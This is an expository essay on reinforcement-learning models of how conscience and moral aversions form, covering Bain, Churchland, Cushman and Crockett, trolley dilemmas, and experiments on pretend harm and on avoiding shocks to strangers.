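# Computational Models of Moral Learning from Reward and Punishment, and Their Welfare Trade-offs

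## Conscience as something learned: the basic ideas

Moral learning is how people come to care about right and wrong, and to treat some acts as forbidden and others as required. According to one old family of theories, it works through reward and punishment. Children receive praise, scolding, affection and pain in response to what they do, and over many such episodes they develop a conscience, the set of motives and feelings that favour conduct they believe is right and oppose conduct they believe is wrong. Psychologists and neuroscientists now express these theories as mathematical models adapted from the study of how animals learn. Economists have used related models to ask which moral feelings a society would benefit from teaching.

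The models also bear on an older question in ethics, because a conscience that makes people averse to harming one person may also keep them from an act that would benefit many. Philosophers and economists often judge such acts by aggregate welfare, the sum of everyone's gains and losses, regardless of how they are distributed. If one person loses 10 units of welfare and three others gain 4 each, aggregate welfare rises by 2, even though one person is much worse off. Whether someone whose conscience was formed by reward and punishment would accept that act is a separate question from whether they should.

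### Two versions of the thesis

Alexander Bain (1818–1903), a Scottish philosopher who helped to found British psychology, gave an early and unusually blunt statement of the view that conscience is learned. In *Moral Science* (1869), in a passage since reprinted as *Conscience Is Learned*, he argued that the distinctive part of conscience comes from education under authority, through punishment. His argument relies on association. Adults forbid an act and inflict pain on a child who does it, increasing the pain if the child persists. The child comes to link the act with the pain, so the thought of the act brings dread. With enough repetition, the dread becomes an aversion to the act itself, which lasts even when nobody is threatening to punish. Bain compared this with the love of money, which people first want for what it buys and sometimes end up wanting for its own sake. A conscience at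 that stage has become "a law to itself", but Bain insisted that it must first depend on authority.

Bain relied on everyday observation and had no experiments. He noted that everyone living in society undergoes discipline, and that people whose families neglected their early training tend to have a weak moral sense. His more interesting cases involve rules with no moral content. A gentleman who broke the code of honour often felt more remorse than one who broke the moral law, and customs about washing, clothing and food could have just as strong a hold on people. Bain's starkest example was suttee, the custom by which a Hindu widow burned herself with her husband's body. He reported that a widow whom others stopped often lived on in remorse and self-humiliation. These reports are second-hand, and they do not separate the effect of punishment from other influences on the widow, such as religious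 belief or grief. They do count against taking the strength of a moral feeling as proof that it is innate.

Even Bain thought punishment only partly explained conscience. He held that self-interest and sympathy are inborn, and that people have some impulse to relieve others' pain that doesn't depend on any benefit to themselves. In his account, society uses penalties to enforce obligations, and praise and esteem to encourage generosity and other conduct beyond obligation.

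The editor's notes to *Conscience Is Learned* quote a 1952 objection from the social psychologist Solomon Asch, who pointed out that people feel they ought to do things even when nothing painful would follow from not doing them, and that they sometimes expect punishment without believing they have done wrong. Bain can answer the first point, because on his account the aversion outlasts the fear that produced it. The second is harder for him to answer. A dissident who expects prison for printing a pamphlet may dread prison but feel no remorse about the pamphlet, so an association between act and punishment cannot be enough to make a conscience. Something else must determine which punishments shape a person's conscience, and Bain's text does little to explain what it is.

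A century and a half later, the philosopher Patricia Churchland used neuroscience to defend a related view in *Conscience* (2019), but she began with attachment, whereas Bain had begun with pain. In her account, warm-blooded animals have to eat about ten times as much, gram for gram, as cold-blooded ones, so animals that could learn where to find food had an advantage. Brains that learn a great deal have to be immature at birth, and immature infants die unless someone looks after them. The circuits for self-care therefore evolved to extend to offspring, so that a mother feels pain when her young are away from her and pleasure when they return. In humans the same concern reaches mates, kin, friends and sometimes strangers. In the introduction, which The Scientist printed as *Book Excerpt from Conscience*, she summarizes her view as "attachment begets caring, and caring begets morality".

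People who care about others still have to learn which rules to follow. A norm here is a standard of conduct that members of a group expect of one another and back with approval and disapproval. In *2016 AAAS Induction*, a speech to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Churchland said that people learn norms through the brain's reward system, which joins the frontal cortex to the basal ganglia, older structures that support habits and skills. Children learn because approval feels good and disapproval feels bad, and they also copy their parents and siblings, often without noticing. Something like a conscience emerges as the growing child absorbs these norms and solves social problems. Undark's interview with Churchland, *On Neuroscience and Morality*, calls this process reinforcement learning, in which an animal observes what follows from its actions and adjusts its behaviour.

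Churchland thinks that temperament, as well as training, explains differences between people. She told Undark that about 1 percent of people are psychopaths, who feel no guilt or remorse and form no strong attachments. If the capacity to feel disapproval varies this much, the same upbringing will produce different consciences. She also acknowledges gaps in the theory, writing in *The Nature of Moral Motivation* (2019) that nobody understands well how the reward system and a knowledge of norms work together, for example to let a person see that a lie is right in one situation and wrong in another.

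Several reviewers of Churchland's *Conscience* accepted most of the science but objected to the conclusions she drew from it. Gordon, writing in The Agonist (2019), argued that even a deeply rooted, evolved feeling does not dictate how we should respond to it, since we can examine it and decide whether to act on it. Similarly, he argued, scientists could explain how humans acquired the ability to reason without establishing which arguments are valid. He added that hostility to outsiders also has an evolutionary basis, yet Churchland condemns it, so she must be relying on some standard besides instinct. In a New York Times review excerpted on Book Marks, Olivia Goldhill made a similar complaint, that the book fails to explore when, or even if, people should rely on their moral intuitions.

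Churchland and these critics disagree less than the reviews suggest. In her 2016 speech, she described the biology as a platform "and only the platform" for morality, and left the choice of particular rules to negotiation, compromise and practical wisdom. In a 2019 conversation with the physicist Sean Carroll, she denied that brain science could endorse utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best total consequences, and said that conscience is certainly not infallible. The critics' objection doesn't challenge her causal account, but it does count against treating that account as a reason to trust the feelings it explains.

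### The arithmetic of a learned aversion

Bain and Churchland describe moral learning in words, which leaves open how fast an aversion grows, how long it lasts and what it responds to. Reinforcement-learning models answer these questions with a few quantities. Reward and punishment cover any outcome or signal that raises or lowers the value a learner puts on what it did, whether it comes from the world, from other people or from within. A scolding counts, and so does a pang of shame. The value of an act is the learner's running estimate of how much reward or punishment the act brings. The prediction error is the difference between the reward received and the reward expected, and it drives the learning. Lockwood and Klein-Flügge (2020), in *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, give the standard rule, which in the notation common for actions reads:

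Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here Q is the estimated value of the act, r is the reward that followed it (negative for a punishment), and r − Q is the prediction error. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much each error changes Q. The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old Q.

Suppose a child shouts indoors, wakes a sleeping baby, and gets a scolding worth −10 on an arbitrary scale. The child has no prior view of shouting, so Q starts at 0, and α is 0.5. This happens three times.

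| Scolding | Value before | Prediction error | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| 2 | −5 | −5 | −7.5 |
| 3 | −7.5 | −2.5 | −8.75 |

Every scolding hurts equally, but each changes the value half as much as the one before, because the child has come to expect more of the punishment. After n scoldings the value is −10 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ), which approaches −10 without reaching it. The learning rate also determines how long past outcomes influence choices. A learner with α = 0.9 reaches −9 after one scolding, and its choices depend almost entirely on the last outcome or two. A learner with α = 0.2 reaches only −4.88 after three scoldings, and earlier outcomes affect its choices for much longer.

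Modellers commonly use a second equation, the softmax function, to convert the difference between the values of two options into the probability of choosing one of them. If keeping quiet has a value of 0, the probability of shouting is 1 / (1 + e^(−βQ)), where Q is the value of shouting and β measures how closely the child's choices follow the values. With β = 0.5, the child shouts half the time before any scolding, about 8 percent of the time after one, and just over 1 percent of the time after three.

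Now suppose the child knows that the baby is out for the afternoon, so shouting will wake nobody and nobody will mind. The stored value of shouting is still −8.75, because the update rule changes Q only after the child has acted and an outcome has followed. This is model-free learning, which stores a value for an action based on its past results but does not represent why it had those results. A model-based learner instead learns what leads to what, then chooses by the value of the expected outcomes. It has learned that shouting wakes the baby and that waking the baby brings a scolding, so it can work out that shouting while the baby is out has an expected value of 0.

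The zero holds only if the scolding depends on the harm. If the parents scold shouting as such, a model-based child expects −10 in an empty house as well, and has good reason to keep quiet. A harmless act can still be punished, and the choices of a learner that looks ahead are only as good as its predictions of what other people will do. But when an act is both harmless and unpunished, the two kinds of learner behave differently, which is why psychologists have turned to the distinction to explain the trolley cases, thought experiments in which harming one person would save several.

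The arithmetic also helps explain Bain's claim that an aversion persists "of its own accord". Under the update rule, the aversion would weaken if the child shouted in the empty house and nothing happened. The value would rise from −8.75 to about −4.4, and after a second harmless shout to about −2.2. But a child who shouts only about once in eighty opportunities will seldom learn that shouting there is harmless. The aversion lasts because the child avoids the experience that would weaken it. This accounts for a lasting reluctance, though perhaps not for remorse, and it falls short of internalisation, in which a person comes to follow a norm for its own sake.

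Some evidence suggests that brains compute quantities of this kind. Bursts of activity in dopamine neurons in the midbrain follow the prediction error. In Lockwood and Klein-Flügge's meta-analysis of 93 studies, the ventral striatum, part of the basal ganglia, had the most robust link with the term "prediction error". This region responds in both social and non-social tasks, and a prediction error can be social, as when people expect someone to like them and discover otherwise. These findings fit Churchland's suggestion that approval works through a general-purpose reward system. They fall short of showing that consciences form this way, because participants in these experiments mostly learn, over a single session, which of two pictures leads to a reward.

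### Three projects with the same mathematics

Researchers use the update rule for three purposes. Some want to explain human morality. They treat r as the rewards and punishments people actually receive, estimate α from behaviour, and judge the model by how well it fits what people do and feel. Others want to design a moral code that serves welfare. They treat r as partly chosen, since a society can decide what to praise and what to make people feel guilty about, and they have to count guilt itself as a loss of welfare. A third group builds agents, usually in software, that behave morally. They write the reward signal directly and judge the result by the agent's conduct.

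Bain already kept explanation and design apart. *Moral Science* treats the standard of right and wrong as one question of ethics, and the nature and origin of conscience as another. Bain answered the first with the welfare of society, which people secure through rules they enforce, and the second with punishment. He saw that punishment need not serve welfare, because those in authority have often used it to impose their own whims and antipathies. Suttee is an extreme example. If Bain was right about the widow's remorse, the learning theory explains it as well as it explains remorse over a theft, and the better it does so, the less we can learn from its success about which rules are worth having.

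Proving that some pattern of guilt would maximise aggregate welfare would not explain the guilt people actually feel either, because they may never have learned that pattern and perhaps could not. Churchland told Carroll that biology limits which rules can work at all. For example, no society could live by a rule that told parents to boil and eat their first-born. In a passage of her book that The Agonist quotes with approval, she says utilitarian calculations might require parents to care for twenty unknown orphans while neglecting their own two babies, which parents generally cannot do. Facts about learning can therefore rule out some codes as unworkable, but they leave many others. Choosing between those requires a view about what matters, including whether aggregate welfare is the right thing to maximise.

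Building an agent is in one way the easiest of the three, since the builder controls every reward. A few penalties of −10 will produce a program that nearly always avoids a forbidden act. This is not evidence that children learn the same way, because a program with a fixed list of prohibitions would behave identically, or that the act deserved to be forbidden. A correct theory of human conscience would not make a safe blueprint either, because a faithful copy would learn pointless or cruel customs as readily as good ones if someone enforced them. Good conduct in ordinary cases also reveals little about the agent. A learner with a stored value of −8.75 for making noise and a learner that foresees a scolding will both keep quiet while the baby sleeps. An observer can tell them apart only when the usual consequences are absent.

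## Learned aversion to acts and calculation of outcomes

The two kinds of learner also behave differently when an act that usually ends badly would, for once, do a great deal of good. Philosophers have argued about such cases since the 1960s. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can flip a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a heavy man off a bridge into its path. One person dies and five survive either way. Yet most people think it permissible to flip the switch, while about 90 percent condemn the push, according to Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*

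Psychologists call the choice to sacrifice one person utilitarian and the refusal deontological, a term for ethical theories that judge acts by rules and duties. The labels describe people's choices, not their reasons. Someone may accept pushing the man off the bridge because they want to save five lives, or because they feel little for him.

### Two targets for value

The psychologist Joshua Greene explained the two cases as a contest between emotion and reasoning. In his account, pushing a man is direct and personal, so it provokes an emotional reaction that overrides the calculation that five lives outweigh one, while flipping a switch provokes a much weaker reaction. Fiery Cushman, also a psychologist, thought this contrast too crude. Working out that five is more than one doesn't motivate anyone to act, so people who choose to save the five must also care about saving them. People who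 refuse to push must also do some thinking, because they have to recognise the act as a push before they can feel averse to it.

In 2013 Cushman proposed that model-free learning assigns value to acts and produces refusals to harm, while model-based learning assigns value to outcomes and usually favours saving more lives. Animal research shows that an act can keep its learned value after its outcome has lost its own. Ayars describes rats that learned to press a lever for food and then ate until they wanted no more. Rats with a brain lesion that stopped the model-based system from guiding their behaviour kept pressing.

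In the switch case, a model-based chooser compares the predicted outcomes and prefers one death to five, provided the chooser cares about the lives and values them roughly equally. Model-based learning doesn't guarantee this, and someone who cared only about avoiding legal trouble could use the same kind of calculation and decide not to flip the switch. Flipping switches has rarely hurt anyone, so the act has a stored value near zero. The model-free system therefore has almost no influence here, and the model-based calculation determines the choice.

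In the footbridge case, the calculation gives the same answer as in the switch case, but the stored value is different. Most people have pushed someone in a playground, or watched one person push another in a film, and have seen tears, injury or a telling-off follow, so pushing a person has acquired a negative value. As with shouting in the empty house, the value stays negative even when a push would save five lives. The two systems favour different choices, which would explain why the footbridge case feels much more like a dilemma than the switch case does.

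Few people have killed anyone, so the theory also has to explain how values form without first-hand experience. Children might acquire them by watching other people, but Ayars calls the evidence for this kind of model-free learning tentative because the brain's prediction-error signals seem weaker when people observe than when they act. *Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013), which develops a very similar theory, suggests two more routes. Adults can tell children what happens to those who hurt others, and the model-based system can simulate acts and their results to update the stored values. If people do learn from such simulations, their aversions are less rigid than those of the child who never shouts in the empty house, because they could gradually unlearn an aversion by thinking about an act that has become harmless, without performing it.

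### Crockett's third system

Crockett also gives a role to the Pavlovian system, which makes people reflexively approach signs of something good and withdraw from signs of something bad. People learn which signs predict harm, but the withdrawal itself is fixed. They may withdraw by not acting at all, which is usually sensible when some of the available acts might end badly. In the footbridge case, the thought of screams and gore would favour doing nothing, however many people are on the track. A model-free value, by contrast, is stored for a particular act in a particular setting, and new experience can change it.

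In Crockett's model, each of the three systems gives every available act a value. The model adds the three values for each act, and the softmax function converts the total into a probability of choosing that act. Crockett describes the systems as experts that vote. Several findings fit the model. Patients with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, which seems to combine model-free and model-based values, are less inclined than other people to refuse to do harm in cases like the push. Refusals are more common under stress, which shifts control from the model-based to the model-free system, and under drugs that enhance serotonin, a chemical messenger that researchers have linked to predictions of bad outcomes.

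The serotonin finding has another possible explanation. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014), in *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?*, note that the drug increased condemnation of harm only in people who were already highly empathetic. We would expect this if serotonin made the victim's suffering more upsetting, in which case the increase would be a response to the outcome rather than the act.

### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

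Physical contact explains only part of the pattern. In a variant that Crockett discusses, a switch opens a trapdoor under the heavy man, and his body stops the trolley. People judge this worse than diverting the trolley onto a side track where the man is standing, although in both cases someone flips a switch and one man dies. The trapdoor plan works only if the trolley hits him, so harming him is a means of saving the five. On the side track, his death is a side effect, since the five would be just as safe if the track were empty. The doctrine of double effect, an old principle in ethics, sometimes permits a harm that is an unavoidable side effect of pursuing a good aim, even where it would be wrong to intend the same harm.

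Cushman explained the difference by treating the choice of a goal as an act that can acquire a value of its own. Someone who wants a sandwich sets the smaller goal of getting cheese, and within that the goal of opening the fridge. If a subgoal has usually led to reward, the person comes to adopt it without working out each time what it will achieve. Harmful subgoals can lose value by the same process. Suppose a child wants a toy and decides to hurt its owner to get it. The owner cries and an adult steps in. If each episode is as punishing as a scolding, three of them give the subgoal "harm a person" a value of −8.75, the same as shouting. The value is the same whether the child hit, bit or pushed, because it attaches to what the child was trying to do.

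An adult who considers opening the trapdoor has to adopt a subgoal that has led to tears and reprimands in the past, while one who considers the side track can adopt the subgoal "divert the trolley", which has no such history. The model-free system therefore discourages opening the trapdoor but has little effect on the choice to use the side track, even though both actions require the same hand movement.

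Crockett explains the same contrast through the Pavlovian system. A model-based chooser searches a tree of possible futures, and the prospect of something terrible can cut the search short, so that later outcomes on that branch count for less. Crockett calls this pruning. Suppose each life is worth 1, and pruning halves the weight of everything on a branch that contains a death. On the side track, the man's death and the rescue are on separate branches, so flipping the switch is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. With the trapdoor, the rescue comes after the death on the same branch, so flipping the switch is worth (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 2. Without pruning, flipping the switch would be worth 4 in both cases.

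The table combines pruning with the other two votes. The numbers are invented, and β is 0.5, as it was for the shouting child.

| Case | Outcomes after pruning | Stored value of the act | Pavlovian withdrawal | Total | Probability of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side track | +4.5 | 0 | −1 | +3.5 | 85% |
| Trapdoor | +2 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 62% |
| Push | +2 | −3 | −2 | −3 | 18% |

These values rank the three cases in the same order as people's judgments. This is weak support for the model, because choosing three numbers freely for each case could produce any order. The model becomes testable only when separate evidence fixes some of the values. The table also shows that this kind of aversion is a weight rather than an absolute prohibition. With these numbers, the chooser would be more likely than not to push if doing so saved more than 11 people.

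### Bodily reactions to pretend harm

Researchers can look for a stored aversion by having people perform an act that is usually violent but that they know to be harmless. In *Simulating Murder* (2012), Cushman, Gray and colleagues asked volunteers to hit an experimenter's shin with a hammer (he wore a plastic pipe under a false trouser leg), smash a rubber hand with a rock, fire a replica handgun in his face, draw a rubber knife across his throat and smack a realistic baby doll against a table. The experimenters told everyone that the acts were pretend and harmless. A second group watched someone else perform the same acts, and a third made similar movements with no violent meaning, such as hammering an imaginary nail or cutting a cardboard loaf.

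The researchers measured total peripheral resistance, which rises when blood vessels constrict, as they tend to do under negative stress. They took readings while participants spent a minute contemplating an act, or in the minute after it. The table gives the average change from each person's resting level.

| Group | Before the act | After the act |
|---|---|---|
| Performed pretend harm | 75 | 47 |
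| Watched pretend harm | 34 | 10 |
| Performed harmless movements | 29 | −28 |

The most important difference is that people who swung the hammer reacted more strongly than those who watched. If people reacted because they pictured a shattered shin, the two groups should have reacted about equally. The difference was already present in the first minute of contemplation, before anyone had done or seen anything, when the averages were 89.8 for people about to perform, 30.7 for people about to watch and 29.9 for the harmless group.

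The experiment has some weaknesses. Of the 108 participants, the researchers excluded 33 from the bodily measurements, mainly because of equipment failures, errors and implausible readings, and one more who declined to perform any of the acts. The difference between performing and watching was barely statistically significant, and participants who performed the acts reported no more negative feeling than those who watched. Performing also differs from watching in other ways, since a person who has to fire a fake gun in a stranger's face may worry about doing it badly or about how it looks.

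Across all three groups, which totaled 71 people, those with stronger bodily reactions were somewhat less willing to endorse harming one person to save many (a correlation of −0.32). In an earlier study by the same team, 51 people counted backwards in sevens under time pressure, and those whose blood vessels constricted more found it less acceptable to push someone off a sinking lifeboat (a correlation of −0.31). That correlation appeared when participants rated acceptability on a seven-point scale, but not when they answered yes or no. It suggests that people who react strongly to stress in general are more reluctant to harm. This is compatible with Cushman's theory but doesn't require it.

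*Simulating Moral Actions* reports results that are harder to reconcile with the theory. In one experiment people acted out dilemmas on a device that gave physical feedback, and in another they wore virtual-reality headsets and pushed against something that felt like a human body. Participants in both experiments were more willing to sacrifice one person for several than people who only read about the dilemma. If the feel of a violent movement produces the aversion, they should have been less willing. This may be because people who can see the victims give their deaths more weight. If that is right, making a dilemma vivid increases both the aversion to the act and the concern about the deaths, and the concern about the deaths can outweigh the aversion.

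### Which aversion predicts moral judgment?

Miller and Cushman (2013), in *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You*, argued that people condemn harm both because they feel for the victim, as many psychologists have assumed, and in large part because they are averse to performing the act themselves. In this view, someone judging another person imagines doing what that person did and takes the resulting discomfort as a sign that it was wrong.

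Miller and colleagues tested the idea by measuring the two aversions separately. To measure aversion to acts, they asked participants how upset they would be to do harmless things that look violent, such as stabbing a fellow actor in the neck with a retractable stage knife. To measure aversion to outcomes, they asked how upset participants would be to see suffering they had not caused, such as someone stepping on broken glass. Participants also judged dilemmas in which harming one person would save several. The table shows how strongly each aversion correlated with judging the harm wrong.

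| Experiment | Sample | Aversion to acts | Aversion to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 330 people | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 93 people | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 73 people in each of two groups | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 23 methods of killing | 0.66 | 0.68 |

In Experiment 1, aversion to acts and aversion to outcomes predicted judgments equally well. The researchers worried that people who had just rated the stage knife would carry that reaction over to the dilemmas, so for Experiment 2 they recruited people who had judged dilemmas two to three years earlier. Aversion to acts still predicted those judgments, and aversion to outcomes added almost nothing to the prediction. In Experiment 3, the researchers hid the aversion questions among unrelated ones and asked each group only about acts or only about outcomes. Again, only aversion to acts predicted condemnation.

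Experiment 4 left out aversion to outcomes and compared two kinds of dilemma. Aversion to acts correlated with condemnation in dilemmas about direct violence (0.38) and in dilemmas where the harm was a side effect and required no physical force (0.31). The second correlation was only borderline significant after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, religiosity and general sensitivity to upsetting events. They took the results as tentative evidence that people can be averse to "doing harm" in the abstract as well as to particular movements.

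These results do not show that aversion to acts matters more in general. Ayars summarises the research as finding that aversion to acts predicts judgment and aversion to outcomes does not, but this holds only for Experiments 2 and 3, not for 1 and 5. Miller and colleagues themselves note that in a dilemma, someone who hates to see suffering has a reason to spare the one victim and a reason to save the other five. The two reasons could cancel out, leaving no correlation between aversion to outcomes and judgment even if people care a great deal about outcomes.

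Experiment 5 avoided this by removing the trade-off. Participants considered 23 ways of killing a terminally ill man who had asked to die, including pills, a pillow and a shot to the head. One group rated how wrong each would be, a second rated how much suffering it would cause, and a third rated how upsetting it would be to act it out in a film. The suffering and upset ratings were almost unrelated, and together they explained 79 percent of the variation in the wrongness ratings, each contributing nearly equally. *Not just bad actions*, a reply to Miller and colleagues, likewise argues that people condemn harm in dilemmas partly because they are concerned about bad outcomes.

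### Is aversion enough?

Ayars accepts that people have learned aversions but questions how much they explain. She first argues that if a negative model-free value fully explains why people condemn the push, such a value must be enough to make an act seem wrong. But people are averse to many acts that they don't consider wrong. Ayars imagines that Sam is drinking coffee in his favourite café when a robber comes in and waves a gun at the customers. The prediction error is enormous, and Sam may never want to enter a café again. Yet he wouldn't regard other customers with moral suspicion or feel guilty if he went back. Condemnation must therefore require something more than aversion.

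The pretend-harm study illustrates the same point, since firing a fake gun at someone's face produced a strong bodily reaction in participants who presumably didn't believe they were doing wrong. A defender might reply that knowing the outcome was harmless cancelled their aversion. Ayars answers that people also know the push would have a good outcome, and they condemn it anyway. She thinks the missing element is probably the recognition that an act breaks a moral rule. Asch made a similar objection to Bain, that the dissident dreads prison without thinking the pamphlet wrong.

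Ayars offers a compromise in which people condemn the push both because they recognise that it breaks a rule against intentional harm and because they feel an aversion to pushing. Cushman later moved in this direction too, combining the habitual system with moral rules that people learn from one another. *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance* (Morris and Cushman, 2018) uses the language of reinforcement learning to describe several explanations of why people follow norms. A learning theory can include rules, because applying a rule is an action, and it can gain value if it has turned out well. But Ayars points out that adding rules makes the theory somewhat less appealing, since it was meant to explain refusals without assuming that people carry rules in their heads.

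The mercy-killing experiment gives the combined theory some support. All 23 methods break the same rule against killing, so the rule alone cannot explain why people judged some much worse than others. How upsetting a method was to imitate helped explain the differences, even after accounting for the suffering people expected. This shows that aversion affects how wrong a killing seems. However, participants rated each method on a scale from the least to the most wrong that killing someone could be, so the experiment does not show whether aversion can make a permissible act seem wrong. The combined theory also does not explain why people treat some learned rules as moral and others, such as parking rules, as mere regulations.

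### Different histories, similar judgments

Ayars argues that if people condemn the push because of what they have learned about physical force, people with different experiences of force should judge it differently, other things being equal. Researchers have found across cultures that boys use physical aggression more than girls do. Boys also watch more violent television and play more violent games, and poor people encounter more violence than rich people. Yet in an online study of 8,778 volunteers, men were only slightly more willing than women to sacrifice one person in footbridge-style cases, and education, culture and religion made little or no difference. Children as young as three condemn the push, which leaves them little time to have had the necessary experiences. Ayars concludes that a central prediction of the theory lacks evidence.

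She anticipates the reply that a small amount of experience may be enough. The update rule makes this reply more precise. If every push brings a child a reward of −10 and the learning rate is 0.5, the value of pushing is −9.7 after five pushes and almost exactly −10 after fifty. A child with ten times the experience therefore has practically the same aversion. In the long run, the aversion depends on how badly pushing usually turns out, which may differ much less between groups than how often they meet violence. Boys who push more may also win more fights, which would weaken the aversion, so the theory makes no clear prediction about boys as a group.

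The reply also needs a source of punishment that nearly every small child encounters. Miller and colleagues describe the psychologist James Blair's proposal that other people's distress is such a source. In Blair's account, people have an inborn tendency to withdraw when they see someone in distress, and acts that regularly cause distress become aversive through repeated pairing with it. A three-year-old may never have been beaten or seen a violent film, but has probably made another child cry. Blair's account shifts part of the explanation from learning to an inborn response, however, and Ayars warns that a defender who relies too heavily on innate dispositions gives up the claim that the judgment comes from reinforcement.

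Ayars's examples of typical and untypical harm are harder for Cushman to explain, because he predicted that typical ways of hurting people would seem worse than unusual ones. Pushing a man off a bridge with a long pole is unusual, but people condemn it as much as pushing him by hand. Ayars also suspects that lightly nudging a man off the edge would seem no better than shoving him hard, although light nudges rarely hurt anyone. Cushman could say that all of these acts count as "harm a person" and share that category's value. But if he explains the difference between pushing and flipping a switch by the physical act, and the similarity between hand and pole by the abstract description, he needs an independent way to tell which description a person is using, or the theory can accommodate any result.

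Comparing existing groups, such as men and women, is a poor test because they differ in much besides their experience of pushing. Researchers can instead control what people learn, as in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, or measure how each person learns. In *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020) found that people rely more on model-free learning when avoiding harm to others than when avoiding harm to themselves, and that the degree of reliance varies with their moral judgments.

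### Intended and foreseen harm

Ayars's remaining objection is to Cushman's account of means and side effects. Cushman compared the subgoal "harm a person" with the subgoal "divert the trolley" and observed that the first has led to worse outcomes in the past. But everyone who reads the switch case knows that diverting the trolley will kill someone, so the proper comparison is between harming a person intentionally and doing something that one foresees will harm a person. Cushman's account can explain why people judge these differently only if it adds one of two assumptions. Either the model-free system assigns values to what people intend and not to what they merely foresee, or intended harm has led to worse outcomes in the past than foreseen harm has.

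Ayars finds little evidence for the first assumption. Miller and colleagues say that aversion can attach to acts defined by their foreseen consequences, which is how they explain the correlation with side-effect dilemmas in Experiment 4. An experiment by Cushman and Adam Morris comes closest to supporting the assumption. Participants chose between numbers, and choosing either 1 or 3 usually led to a blue state. When a participant chose 1 and unexpectedly reached a green state with a large reward, they were more likely to choose 3 on the next turn, even though 3 hadn't produced the reward. The value had apparently attached to "get to blue", which 1 and 3 had in common. But participants both aimed at blue and foresaw it, so the experiment doesn't show whether the value attached to the outcome they aimed at or to the one they foresaw.

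Ayars also doubts the second assumption. Death is the same harm whether it is a means or a side effect, so the harm itself cannot explain the difference. One study found that people feel more pain when someone hurts them on purpose than by accident, but harm that someone foresees and accepts is not an accident. Punishment might differ, but Ayars argues that adults rarely excuse a child for harm the child foresaw. If a child grabs a toy from a shelf knowing that everything else will fall and break, "I didn't mean to break it" is a poor defence. The double-effect exemption requires that the aim be permissible, the harm unavoidable and the good large enough to justify it, and few childhood incidents meet all these conditions.

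A defender could reply that adults may punish foreseen harm less severely than intended harm without excusing it, and that a small difference in severity over many episodes would be enough to teach the distinction. This is possible, but adults who punish intended harm more harshly already draw the distinction, so learning explains only how they pass it on and not why they draw it.

Cushman and Young (2011) propose instead that some moral distinctions come from the way people ordinarily attribute cause and intention, even in situations with no moral content. They apply this to the difference between acting and failing to act. A person who knocks an object over seems to have caused and intended the result more than a person who lets it fall, so knocking over a child seems morally worse than letting the child fall. If the same holds for the distinction between means and side effects, the model-free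 system doesn't have to learn it from punishment, because people already draw it when they judge intention.

Crockett's pruning account also avoids both assumptions. It requires only that the death occurs at a different place in the tree of possible futures, not that people have suffered differently for intended and foreseen harm, so Ayars acknowledges that her objection applies less to it. Some philosophers now argue more generally that moral judgment depends on three or more systems, whose interactions account for everyday failures of moral behaviour as well as its successes. Each added system makes it easier to fit judgments that people have already made, so the theory also needs to predict something else. If the pruning account is right, people who give up on profitable plans in a money game because the plans begin with a loss should also see an unusually large moral difference between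 the trapdoor and the side track.

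## Learning which actions hurt other people

Adults don't notice or punish all the harm that children do, but a child who pulls a friend's hair usually sees or hears the result and may learn from it without a scolding. The update rule covers this case if r stands for an outcome for another person. Lockwood and Klein-Flügge use the term "prosocial prediction error" when people learn which of their own actions bring reward to others or spare them punishment. The error is the difference between what happened to the other person and what the learner expected. Observational learning is different because the learner watches other people act and sees what happens to them as a result.

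Suppose Maya pushes her brother on a swing. She expects him to enjoy it, so the push has a value of +2. He falls off and cries, an outcome she values at −6. The prediction error is −8, and with a learning rate of 0.5 the value of pushing drops to −2. The −6 reflects both how badly he is hurt and how much Maya minds. Learning what hurts people contributes to a conscience only if the learner also cares about their pain. A girl who wanted to hurt her brother could be just as surprised by the fall, remember it just as well, and push harder next time.

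### Avoiding shocks to a stranger

Lockwood and colleagues tested in 2020 whether people learn differently when someone else will suffer for their mistakes. They recruited 41 adults and analysed the choices of 36. The researchers first adjusted an electric shock until each participant found it moderately painful. The participant then met a stranger only by waving a gloved hand around a door, so neither knew who the other was. Participants tried to avoid shocks to themselves in some blocks and to the stranger in others. They received no shocks during the task, but they knew that each person would get a tenth of their accumulated shocks afterwards.

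Each trial had two steps. Participants first chose between two pictures, each of which led to its usual coloured zone about 70 percent of the time and to the other zone otherwise. In that zone, they chose between two more pictures and then saw a symbol for shock or no shock. The chance of a shock from each of these pictures drifted throughout the session, so participants had to keep learning.

The two kinds of learning lead to different choices after a rare route. Suppose the left picture usually leads to the blue zone, but this time it leads to the yellow zone, where a shock follows. A model-free learner switches to the right picture because it got a shock after choosing left. A model-based learner works out that the danger is in the yellow zone and that the right picture usually leads there, so it stays with the left.

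| Route | Outcome | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | No shock | Stays | Stays |
| Common | Shock | Switches | Switches |
| Rare | No shock | Stays | Switches |
| Rare | Shock | Switches | Stays |

Participants showed both the model-free pattern (an effect of 0.77 standard deviations) and the model-based pattern (0.53). When the shocks were for the stranger, the model-free pattern became stronger (an effect of 0.39, p = 0.027), while the model-based pattern stayed about the same. The researchers also fitted a learning model with a weight that runs from 0 for purely model-free choice to 1 for purely model-based choice. The average weight was 0.55 when participants chose for themselves and 0.45 when they chose for the stranger, so they used a mixture in both conditions, with a modest shift toward model-free choice for the stranger.

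Almost all of the difference came from trials that followed a shock. Participants were quicker to abandon a choice that had just hurt the stranger than one that had just hurt themselves, whichever route had led to the shock. After a trial without a shock, they behaved the same way for themselves and the stranger. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because people who had stopped caring about the stranger's results would respond less to the stranger's shocks. Reaction times were also similar, and participants rated the stranger's shocks just as unpleasant as their own. Lockwood and colleagues acknowledge that these checks don't rule out every alternative. For example, hurting someone might leave a person distracted or unsure what to do next.

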